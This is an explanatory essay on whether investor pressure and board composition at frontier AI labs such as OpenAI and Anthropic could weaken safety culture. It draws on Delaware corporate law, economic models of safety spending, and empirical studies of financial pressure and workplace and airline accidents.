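# Can board composition and investor pressure erode safety culture at frontier AI labs?

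## Boards, investors and safety culture: the background

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This work takes enormous computing power, so the labs raise money from venture capital funds, larger technology companies and, lately, the stock market. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors' demands, and the directors investors help choose, could lead managers to spend less on preventing harm and pay less attention to employees who warn of it.

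Whether board composition and investor pressure can erode safety culture at frontier AI labs depends partly on company law, which determines who can put pressure on whom. It also depends on how organisations treat bad news, a subject the nuclear industry took up seriously after the Chernobyl accident.

### What a board does, and for whom

A board of directors is a small group that oversees a company's managers. Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board either manages the business or directs those who do. In practice, directors hire and fire the chief executive, oversee long-term plans, and leave daily operations to the executives.

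Stockholders ordinarily elect a company's directors and can remove them, and only stockholders can sue them for failing in their duties. Companies also often pay directors partly in shares. When Anthropic announced its own unusual governance structure, it concluded from this that all the main mechanisms of accountability push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic had a reason to stress the point, because it was introducing a remedy, but its account of the mechanics is standard.

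Owning a share of the profits and choosing the board can come apart, though. Since Google's listing in 2004, many founders have kept control through dual-class stock, in which their own shares carry extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta this way, as LexPlug's *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a case summary, explains. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Microsoft owns 27 per cent and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation 26 per cent, yet only the Foundation appoints the board, writes Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*

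Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders two main duties. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation's benefit rather than their own, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that, under a presumption called the business judgment rule, judges will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest, took due care and acted in good faith.

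If the directors of an AI company hold back a finished model for six months of extra testing and lose customers to a rival, the business judgment rule very probably protects them. It would also protect directors who read the same test results, judged the danger small and released the model at once. Ordinary company law therefore leaves a board a good deal of choice about safety, and most of the pressure on that choice comes from director elections and the share price rather than the courts.

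In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery considered how far directors' duty to stockholders extends. James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, argued that most stockholders own a slice of the whole economy, so directors who serve them must avoid harming the rest of it through externalities, the costs a business imposes on people outside it. The court disagreed, holding that directors must seek the long-term value of their own firm and that no stockholder can compel them to weigh damage elsewhere.

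Directors may still choose to weigh harm to outsiders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) accepts the ruling but criticises Vice Chancellor Laster's rhetoric for obscuring that freedom, since the business judgment rule protects a board that decides to avoid an externality. The one firm limit is that directors may not knowingly break the law for profit. Laster concluded that state corporate law is "a poor vehicle for addressing externalities" and that legislatures should restrain them directly. So where no statute covers a danger from AI, company law allows the directors of an ordinary corporation to protect outsiders but does not require it.

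### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, OpenAI since October 2025 (Fortune, 2026). A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must, under the Delaware Code, balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term.

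The provisions for enforcing the duty to balance are much weaker than its wording suggests. Directors owe no duty to outsiders because of their interest in the public benefit, so a member of the public harmed by a reckless release could not sue under this law for a failure to balance. Directors satisfy their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Every two years the company must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted its purpose, but the board sets the objectives and decides how to measure progress, and the company need not publish the statement unless its own rules require it.

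Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic began trading as a $1.5 trillion company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), so 2 per cent would be $30 billion of stock, but plaintiffs now need only $2 million, which is within reach of many funds and some individuals. In a private company, they still need the full 2 per cent. The OpenAI Foundation's equity was worth about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If that was 26 per cent of the company, plaintiffs then needed roughly $11 billion of stock.

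Even a stockholder who meets the threshold may have little desire to sue over a decision that endangered others but was profitable for the company. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) reports scholars' doubts that these statutes can hold directors accountable when they sacrifice everyone else's interests. Some scholars think the form is nearly redundant because ordinary directors already have so much freedom, but it is perhaps more useful than that. A board that wants to spend heavily on safety can cite its legal purpose when investors complain. A board that doesn't want to can no longer claim that the law forbids it, although the form gives nobody new the power to enforce that purpose.

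Both companies have therefore added a mission guardian, a body with no ordinary profit motive that can appoint directors or overrule investors to protect the company's purpose. OpenAI's is the Foundation, and Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that Anthropic's legal form could lead some investors to discount the stock. That would be a case of capital pressure, which is any demand from a company's financiers that penalizes its managers for delays or safety spending.

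### Safety culture, safety spending and accidents

Investigators of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster at first blamed the operators, who had put the reactor into a dangerously unstable state. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl* recounts a later finding that nobody had ever stated a number of vital operating rules, so the operators had not broken them. Nobody had told the operating organisation either about the characteristics that made this type of reactor extremely hazardous at low power.

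The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advised the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the panel defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". More recently, the agency has described it in terms of shared attitudes, norms, beliefs and values, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* reports. For an AI company, safety culture means the shared habits that determine whether people report dangers, whether anyone listens to them, and whether they can stop work.

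Safety investment, as distinct from safety culture, is the money, staff, computing power and time that a company gives to preventing harm, including the delays it accepts for that purpose. The two often go together, and the IAEA panel counted adequate resources among the requirements of a good culture. But a lab could employ hundreds of safety researchers and never change a release date because of their findings, while a junior engineer at a poorer lab could halt a training run and be thanked for it. The panel similarly thought procedures inadequate if people follow them mechanically. It also expected self-deception, predicting that everyone in the industry would reply "But this is what we do already" after reading its description of good practice.

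Accident rates differ from both because they also depend on luck. A careless plant can go years without an accident, and the panel claimed only that a plant's safety record reflects its culture "in the long term".

### From an investor's demand to an accident

The suspicion that investors erode safety culture is a chain of separate claims, which are easier to see in an ordinary business than in an AI lab. At a bus company, for example, mechanics might notice that the brakes on a new model wear out sooner than the manual predicts.

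1. Financiers want growth or repayment by a certain date, which makes delay expensive. The bank that paid for the buses wants all of them on the road by September, so the mechanics' letter about the brakes goes unanswered until October.
2. Financiers influence who joins the board, and the new directors know more about finance than about the technology. When the letter does reach the board, nobody in the room can tell that it matters, and the chair moves on to ticket sales.
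3. The board decides what managers earn their bonuses for. The depot manager's bonus depends on punctuality, so she puts the brake inspection into next year's plan.
4. Managers set the safety budget and decide who has stop authority, the power to halt work as opposed to merely advising a halt. The chief mechanic finds a bad set of brakes and recommends withdrawing the bus. The timetable office keeps it in service.
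5. Employees learn from what happens to their colleagues. A driver who complained of a soft pedal lost shifts afterwards, and the next driver to feel one keeps quiet.
6. Harm follows when no barrier is left. A warning light comes on at the top of a hill, the driver has grown used to ignoring it, and the bus does not stop at the bottom.

Any of these steps may fail to happen. A lender may care a lot about lawsuits after a crash. A founder with most of the votes can ignore the other investors, for better or worse. When Anthropic announced its trust, it argued that commercial success and public benefit seldom conflict in day-to-day decisions, and that the trouble comes from rare, extreme ones. If so, a lab might look healthy for years, and this chain of steps would matter on only a few occasions.

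Pressure can also come from employees and suppliers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies have guarded against stockholders while giving large stakes to employees and to suppliers of computing power. It calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profits as much as any stockholder does and can also cripple the company by leaving. Its main example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and reinstated him within days, after employees threatened to resign en masse.

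A bad safety culture can also develop without investors, as it did at Chernobyl, which the Soviet state owned. Showing that investors caused a lab to ignore warnings therefore requires evidence of a connection between the two, in addition to evidence that the lab ignored the warnings.

### What erosion would look like

Since attitudes are hard to observe, the IAEA panel drew up questions about things that an outsider could check. Does the corporate board have expertise in nuclear safety? How does the standing of the senior safety manager compare with that of the heads of other functions? When safety delays the start-up of a plant, do managers use the occasion to show that safety comes first? These carry over to AI companies with little change, and the industry's own circumstances suggest some further signs:

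- A falling share of computing power for safety work. The share can fall while the amount rises, if the company is growing fast, so both figures matter.
- Less time for testing between the completion of a model and its release. Better automated tests could explain some of the reduction.
- Weaker written commitments, as when a promise to halt becomes a promise to consider halting. A company may have learned that the old promise was a poor one, so it matters what replaced it and what the company stood to gain.
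- Departures of safety staff, above all of those who give safety as their reason. AI researchers change jobs often, and the fair comparison is with other teams at the same company.
- Objections that managers overruled, and what became of the people who raised them. A record with no objections in it is not reassuring, because employees may have given up.

Each of these has innocent explanations, but those explanations would be less plausible if several occurred together soon after a change in the board or a large fundraising.

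Accident counts are a poor measure of a lab's catastrophic risk. The accidents that people fear most from AI are a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, and the count for such events is nearly always zero. If one lab runs a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year and a reckless one runs 3 per cent, their chances of a clean record after five years are 95 and 86 per cent. An observer will most likely see two clean records and learn almost nothing about which lab is safer. To be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk is below 1 per cent, the observer would need about 300 accident-free years in total from similar labs, and the systems change far too quickly for that.

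Smaller incidents are more common, and they are useful evidence if they have the same causes as the large ones. But the number recorded depends on whether staff report them. The IAEA panel praised plants where staff report even errors with no apparent consequences, and the records of such a plant will make it look less safe than one where staff hide their errors.

### Who owns the labs

Ownership and control differ a good deal from one developer to the next. Two of the companies below reached the stock market in 2026. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June without settling on a date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads that company's filing to mean that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust, despite its majority.

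| Main American developers | Owners and control, December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, other investors and staff; the Foundation appoints the board |
| Anthropic | Public stockholders, business partners, founders and staff; the trust elects most directors, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of general votes |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, whose founders hold shares with extra votes |
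| Meta | Public stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes |
| xAI | SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which listed its shares in June 2026 |

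## Why investor pressure might reduce safety spending, and why it might not

The managers of any lab, whoever owns it, must decide how much to spend on preventing an accident. A simple model shows where investors might distort that decision, and how much of the shortfall in safety spending would exist even without their pressure.

### A model of safety spending

Suppose a company that spends nothing on safety has a probability p0 of causing a catastrophe, and each extra billion dollars removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If the company spends s, the probability falls to p0·exp(−k·s), where k measures how effectively spending reduces risk. The decision-maker would lose L in a catastrophe, so their total expected cost is s + L·p0·exp(−k·s). This is lowest when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which happens at s = ln(k·p0·L)/k.

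Now take some invented values. Let p0 be 10 per cent and k be 0.5 per $1 billion, so that each billion removes about 39 per cent of the remaining risk. An accident would do $10 trillion of harm to society, the company is worth $1 trillion, and its manager bears a tenth of the company's loss. (No manager has $100 billion to lose. The assumption is only that the manager gives the company's loss a tenth of its proper weight when setting the budget.)

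| Whose loss counts | L | Best spending | Remaining chance of accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society's | $10 trillion | $12.4 billion | 0.02 per cent |
| The company's | $1 trillion | $7.8 billion | 0.2 per cent |
| The manager's | $100 billion | $3.2 billion | 2 per cent |

The gap between $12.4 billion and $7.8 billion comes from limited liability. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they leave the other $9 trillion of harm out of their calculations. The gap between $7.8 billion and $3.2 billion comes from the manager's incentives. Both gaps are $4.6 billion because limited liability and the manager's incentives each divide L by ten. But the second step adds far more expected harm to society, which rises from $2 billion to $20 billion at the first step and to $200 billion at the second.

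Shareholders should dislike the second gap too, because it saves the company $4.6 billion but adds $18 billion to its own expected losses. The gap depends on the manager feeling the whole cost of safety spending but only a tenth of the loss. A manager whose sole interest was a tenth of the shares would bear a tenth of both and would choose to spend $7.8 billion on safety. Shareholder-value governance, if it worked perfectly, would therefore close the second gap and leave the first one open.

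Directors can also get p0 wrong. A director who is loyal to the company but puts the danger at 1 per cent instead of 10 will choose $3.2 billion, the same figure as the conflicted manager. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, calls the manager's failing the conflict problem and the director's the competence problem. Weiss warns that outsiders put on a board to protect the public may be less conflicted but also less competent, since they know less about the technology than the founders do.

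### Harm beyond what a company can pay

Economists have studied the first gap for decades. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed people and firms that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as though it were $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and invest too little in running it safely.

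In Shavell's model, a firm with few enough assets takes no care, and above that point care increases with assets. Likewise, in the invented example, a firm with less than $20 billion to lose spends nothing on safety. This weakens the case for suspecting investors, because a company whose value rises from $20 billion to $1 trillion gains a reason to be careful. But the harm it could do has probably grown too, so the reassurance is limited.

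Shavell found the problem milder when firms pay only if they were negligent, because a firm that takes the care a court requires owes nothing. But a negligence rule would not be enough here. If courts required $12.4 billion of safety spending, it would be cheaper for the company to spend $7.8 billion and accept an expected $2 billion in damages. Only a company worth more than about $3.7 trillion would comply. Insurers could help if they could observe a lab's precautions and set premiums accordingly, but part of the premium would cover losses the company would never have borne itself, so it has less reason to buy insurance.

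### Bonuses and share prices

One possible reason a manager would give the company's loss so little weight is that companies reward what they can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. It uses the example of proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of these proposals expect teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

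When an employer can measure one task but not another, the best bonus rate for the measured task is proportional to B1 − B2·(C12/C22). B1 and B2 are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C12/C22 is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort, which depends on how burdensome the worker finds different mixes of the two. Suppose an hour of product work is worth $300 to a lab, an hour of safety testing is worth $500, and engineers drop 36 minutes of testing for every extra hour of product work. The best bonus for product work is then zero, because each extra hour displaces $300 worth of testing. Engineers on a flat salary can still get the testing done, because in this theory people do a certain amount of work without any bonus.

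Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to split the jobs, so that some employees do the measurable tasks and others do the rest. A lab with a separate safety team has done this. But the person who chooses the release date still oversees both teams, so the split doesn't solve the problem at that level unless the safety team has the authority to stop a release.

This is an incomplete argument against investors. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe what a sensible employer would do, and sensible owners with $1 trillion at stake would not pay their managers for growth alone. Owners who do so must either undervalue the unmeasured work or have no better way to pay people. The second explanation is quite likely at a young company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that startups pay in shares because they have little else to offer. It also considers awards that would shrink after AI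 accidents, but identifies two difficulties. Safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it gains great influence over pay, and such awards usually pay out after three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear.

A second possibility is that managers are trying to impress the stock market. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) showed that managers can have reason to raise this year's profits at the expense of later ones even if investors are never fooled. Economists had previously argued that the share price would fall if a manager did this. But investors use current earnings to forecast later ones, and because they know that managers inflate current earnings, they discount every company's. A manager who didn't inflate earnings would have them discounted anyway, so no manager wants to be the first to stop, even though all of them would be better off if nobody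 did it.

Stein's formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the ordinary required return is 10 per cent, managers sell a tenth of their shares at today's price, and each extra dollar of current earnings raises the market's forecast for every future year by 20 cents. Managers will then reject any investment that returns less than 47 per cent. Managers give today's price more weight at a company that may face a takeover or will soon need to issue shares, and less at one with plenty of cash. By this logic, a stock market listing has mixed effects, because it gives a company a lot of cash but also a share price that its staff can check daily.

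The argument applies only to spending that outsiders cannot see. They can see a new factory, or a safety institute with a name and a director, but they cannot easily tell another month of testing from slow engineering, so a lab is more likely to cut the testing. Stein also expected less of this behaviour at startups, because their current earnings reveal little about their future. Investors in an AI lab may instead look at revenue growth or the newest model's test scores, in which case the lab would be tempted to inflate those.

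Michael Jensen, whose view Stein set out to dispute, thought that managers become short-sighted when they own too little stock, and that market pressure mostly stops them from wasting money. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* makes the related argument that even a trader who holds a stock for a week gains when the company announces a good ten-year project, because the price rises at once. But the price rises only if investors can tell that the project is good, and they have little evidence to judge safety spending by when its benefit is a catastrophe that doesn't happen.

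### The race between rivals

Competition could reduce safety spending even at a lab with no investors. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which companies race to build AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. As more companies enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety. They may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because a rival's catastrophe could ruin them even if they dropped out.

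The safety-spending model can include both effects. If there is an even chance that a rival causes the catastrophe whatever this company does, the company's own precautions do half as much good, and its best budget falls from $7.8 billion to $6.4 billion. The cost of delay can lower the budget more. If each billion spent on safety also forfeits $9 billion of expected winnings by letting rivals get ahead, the best budget falls to $3.2 billion, which is again the conflicted manager's figure.

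Labs can race for reasons other than money. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, observe that even engineers who worry about the risks and care little for pay want to work where the most advanced systems are. A cautious nonprofit could lose them to a bolder one. Investors probably intensify the race, because few organisations could afford to enter it without their money, but a single lab that removed its investors would still be competing.

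In the race model, a company that can convincingly commit to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too, and when there are few competitors, giving them more resources can make them safer. Rivals would not believe a promise that investors could easily overturn, which is a point in favour of mission guardians.

### The case for investors

The model also contains a strong argument on the investors' side. In it, a company that cares only about its own $1 trillion reduces the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent, so self-interest alone removes 98 per cent of the risk. *Why AI Safety Should Be For Profit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that lawsuits, fines and nervous investors move companies more than conscience does, and that costly data breaches created the computer security industry. The weak point is that breaches happen all the time, so companies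 learned what they cost by suffering them, which isn't possible with a tail risk.

Customers add to this pressure. A hospital or a bank will pay more for a system that doesn't invent records. Some of the work that makes a model dependable, such as teaching it to follow instructions, also makes it less dangerous. But customers are paying to protect themselves, so a bank has no commercial reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, unless it fears being associated with the result.

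Patient investors could do more for safety. Safety research on the most capable systems requires access to them, and therefore a lot of capital. A lab with several years of funding can also accept a delay that would put a lab with three months of funding out of business. Weiss argues that limiting investors' profits, as OpenAI once did, may backfire, because investors who cannot share in a distant success have less reason to give up income now for stricter safety standards. Investors' patience makes a difference only if safety eventually pays off.

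The most ambitious argument concerns shareholders who own a little of everything. Suppose a pension fund has a stake in every listed company, including the lab, and $4 trillion of the $10 trillion harm would fall on those companies. The fund's ideal safety budget for the lab is $10.6 billion, most of the way to society's figure. The fund also owns shares in the lab's listed rivals, so it gains little from a race among them. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) warn that if managers serve such owners, their companies might exploit their joint monopoly power without making an agreement that antitrust authorities could attack.

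But such funds don't currently control the labs, and under the Delaware ruling on Meta they cannot force directors to consider the funds' other investments. Much of the harm would also fall on people who own no shares.

Hart and Zingales offer another reason for hope, which is that shareholders have consciences. In their model, a shareholder who feels responsible for a decision votes for the cleaner option if the weight they give other people's losses exceeds the profit sacrificed divided by the damage avoided. Raising the lab's budget from $7.8 billion to $12.4 billion costs shareholders $2.8 billion, net of the losses they avoid, and spares everyone else an expected $16.2 billion. Such a shareholder would therefore vote for the increase if they valued a dollar lost by someone else at more than about 17 cents. Such votes do occur. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022)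 describes shareholders pressing companies for environmental and social measures that may lower the companies' market value.

### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales also explained why shareholders' consciences may have little effect, a result they called amoral drift. A bidder offers a good price for a clean company, planning to run it in a dirty but more profitable way. Shareholders who would have voted against the dirty policy sell anyway, because each owns too few shares to decide the outcome and so doesn't feel responsible. Directors who want to keep their seats therefore adopt the dirty policy before any bidder arrives.

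No outsider can buy control of OpenAI or Anthropic against the wishes of those who hold it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore rebuilt the theory of amoral drift around "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers a lab cannot do without, rather than outside buyers. Tallarita's *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) drew a similar lesson from Sam Altman's dismissal and return at OpenAI. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes Tallarita's article as saying that a watertight defence against drift may be possible, but "no corporate planner has come up with one".

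The argument has several premises, and they are not equally sound.

The best-supported claim is that investors can put pressure on a lab without holding any votes. Weiss points out that even directors who care only about the public may give in if the alternative is to watch the company fail. A lab that must raise billions every year is always close to facing that choice, though the pressure should ease once the lab has money in the bank. It is less certain what investors want. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to new systems, which could make them care more about speed than profit.

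It is plausible but unproven that indispensable employees want profit. OpenAI's staff had reason to fear for their shares when the board dismissed Altman. An employee share sale that closed a few months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, and outside buyers had begun to pull out of such deals. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* acknowledges that it is speculating about what drove events. Loyalty to Altman, or a belief that the board had blundered, would also explain the staff's threat to resign. Scarce employees can also leave because they are concerned about safety. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, note that the researchers who seemed most concerned with safety eventually left OpenAI to found possible competitors. Their departure removed a counterweight to the profit motive, but it also shows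 that such people have bargaining power if a lab wants to keep them.

A supplier's power over a lab depends on whether the supplier would use it. Altman said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers, but a cutoff would also have wrecked Microsoft's investment. The threat became believable in 2023 because Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff and could have carried on without OpenAI.

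Fried and Reiter reject the last premise, that nothing counteracts the pressure to cut safety spending. They accept that mission guardians may do too little, but think the guardians may also do too much, harming investors and defeating their own purpose. Tallarita's suggestions lie between these positions: outside scrutiny of the board, incentives for directors to pursue the social goal, and directors who see the risks differently from the developers. Tallarita sees making safety profitable as the best hope for private governance, but ultimately leaves catastrophic risk to governments.

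*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that drift may be inevitable. That claim is hard to refute without a date, since a company that has kept to its mission for ten years could still drift later.

### Telling the theories apart

In the model, a manager with a conflict of interest, a sincere sceptic and a company in a fierce race all set the safety budget at $3.2 billion, so it is hard to tell from a low budget what caused it. The theories differ in what should make the budget change.

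| Suspected cause | What should happen if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Limited liability | Spending rises when the company has more to lose or the law makes it pay for more; a new board makes little difference |
| Pay for measurable tasks | Neglect is worst in work that is hard to measure, and follows changes in bonuses |
| Pleasing the market | Unseen work shrinks before a fundraising, while published safety budgets hold up |
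| The race | Spending falls when rivals catch up, at nonprofit and founder-controlled labs too, and recovers under a rule that binds everyone |
| Amoral drift | Mission-led labs grow more like ordinary ones, in steps that follow funding rounds or threats to leave |
| Sincere disagreement about the danger | Spending follows new evidence of risk, whatever the state of the company's finances |

If diversified ownership protects the public, labs where diversified funds have real voting power should also be more careful than labs controlled by a founder.

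Share prices are a poor test of whether markets reward long-term thinking. They tend to rise when companies announce new investments, which Jensen took as evidence that markets do. Stein replied that this fits the opposite view equally well, because if managers reject all but the most lucrative projects, any project they announce is excellent news for investors.

These comparisons are difficult for AI labs because a lab typically raises money just as its rivals catch up, its models become more capable and its staff doubles. A cut in testing that year would therefore fit at least four rows of the table. Older industries offer clearer cases, in which a company's debts or owners changed while its technology and competitors stayed much the same.

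## Statistical studies of financial pressure and accidents

Much of what economists know about financial pressure and safety comes from injury logs. American employers with 11 or more workers generally have to record every injury that needs more than first aid. Two federal agencies, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, have collected these records from individual workplaces, so researchers can compare a factory's injuries with its parent company's accounts. Injuries are common enough to study statistically, but they are a weaker guide to disasters, as the coal industry illustrates.

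### Earnings forecasts

Stock market analysts forecast the earnings of listed companies, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it misses the forecast. eBay's fell 22 per cent after its earnings for one quarter of 2004 were one cent a share below the forecast. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examined whether managers who are anxious to avoid such a fall neglect safety. The study covered firms that had met the forecast or beaten it by no more than two cents a share, because earlier research had found that such firms manipulate their earnings unusually often.

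Caskey and Ozel's data covered 868 firms from 2002 to 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at firms that just met earnings forecasts and 3.69 at the rest. After adjustment for other differences, the gap was 5 to 15 per cent, and Caskey and Ozel put it at roughly 12 per cent in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Among the firms that just met forecasts, injuries were higher where output per employee had risen and where discretionary spending had fallen. Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so Caskey and Ozel used discretionary spending as a proxy, though it includes many other expenses.

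The firms' forecasts were not randomly assigned, and managers who manipulate earnings may also be careless in other ways. A rush of orders would raise both earnings and injuries, but it does not explain the pattern. If it did, the firms that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had the most injuries, and they had fewer.

Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that workplaces became less safe when companies lost analysts. They studied eight closures and eight mergers of brokerage houses, which left some companies with fewer analysts for reasons unrelated to those companies. Injury rates at the affected workplaces then rose by 33.2 per cent relative to similar workplaces elsewhere. If forecasts lead managers to cut corners, losing analysts should have made these workplaces safer. Bradley and colleagues concluded that analysts monitor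 managers as well as pressing them. The published version of the paper adds that managers discuss safety more on earnings calls when more analysts follow the company.

The size of that effect is hard to believe. A brokerage closure or merger typically costs a company one analyst, but in the same paper, moving from a thinly covered company to a heavily covered one, a difference of several analysts, lowers injuries by only 16.4 per cent. Even that figure comes from the simplest version of the analysis. Abdulsalam (2022), in *Do Financial Analysts Influence Employee Treatment?*, also studied brokerage mergers and reported that companies treated their employees better after losing analysts. Employee treatment covers more than injuries, so the two findings don't flatly contradict each other, but the apparent conflict makes it risky to rely on either.

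Caskey and Ozel's result has held up better. Bradley and colleagues ran eight versions of the test on their own data and found more injuries at firms that just met forecasts in all of them. A 2023 article in *Organization Science*, summarised by UCLA Anderson Review, found injury rates 10 per cent higher at companies under attack from short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. A target that managers can only just reach seems to be worse for safety than scrutiny.

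### Debt and cash

A company can also neglect safety because it is short of money. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records for 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of 2,251 firms. When a firm's debt rose by about 22 per cent of its assets, a fairly large increase, injuries at a given workplace were 5.6 per cent higher the next year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5 per cent. Injuries rose after the debt did, not before, so compensation claims and repairs probably weren't driving the borrowing.

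Firms that borrow heavily may differ from others in many ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for and found three events that changed how much cash a company had without directly affecting its workplace safety.

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35. Injuries fell at companies that had foreign profits, relative to similar companies that had none.
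- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, some companies happened to have a lot of debt falling due. Their injuries rose relative to others'.
- Oil prices swung widely during the 2000s. When they were high, injuries fell in the non-oil businesses of companies that also produced oil.

Cohn and Wardlaw calculated that a large increase in cash flow, equal to about 15 per cent of a company's assets, would reduce injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 per cent. These figures are rough because they had to estimate how much cash each event delivered. The credit-crisis comparison is the weakest, because the two groups of companies were already following different trends before the crisis, and the oil comparison covers only 150 workplaces at 19 companies. However, a hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated episodes.

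Other studies have not always found a link between financial pressure and accidents. Bradley and colleagues, using OSHA records for much the same years, found no significant link between debt and injuries. They also found more injuries at companies with more free cash flow. Cutting safety spending frees up cash in the short run, which could explain the second result. An older study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at indebted firms, though Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that it measured violations rather than injuries.

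Shareholders seem to lose from the extra injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated, with many caveats, that each injury costs the company about $99,000 in wages, lost production and other costs, and that a firm with an injury rate well above average is worth about 6 per cent less. This resembles the second gap in the model of safety spending, where managers spend less than even a selfish shareholder would want. It also supports one argument for investors, which is that a lab with plenty of capital has less need to economise on testing.

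### Airlines near their profit targets

Airline accidents are closer to what people fear from AI than workplace injuries such as back sprains are, because they can kill many outsiders at once. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4 per cent lower accident rate the following year (3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42). The relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which counts against the explanation that some airlines simply have good managers who both make money and avoid accidents.

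Profits made no clear difference to accidents at the largest carriers. Rose suggested that this might be because they can raise money more easily or because the aviation regulator watches them more closely, but could not tell which. The estimates for separate groups were too imprecise to prove that the link between profits and accidents differed between large and small airlines. The link with incidents, the near misses and other hazards that airlines report, did differ. Profitable small carriers reported fewer incidents, while profitable large carriers reported more, perhaps because careful airlines are also careful about reporting.

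BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates* describes Peter Madsen's later analysis of 133 American airlines, which had 915 accidents between 1990 and 2007. The risk was highest at airlines very close to their profit target. For every 10 per cent that results departed from the target in either direction, an accident became 7 per cent less likely. An airline far below its target was therefore safer than one that almost met it, which does not fit Rose's straight-line relationship. Madsen thinks earlier research produced contradictory answers because it assumed such a relationship.

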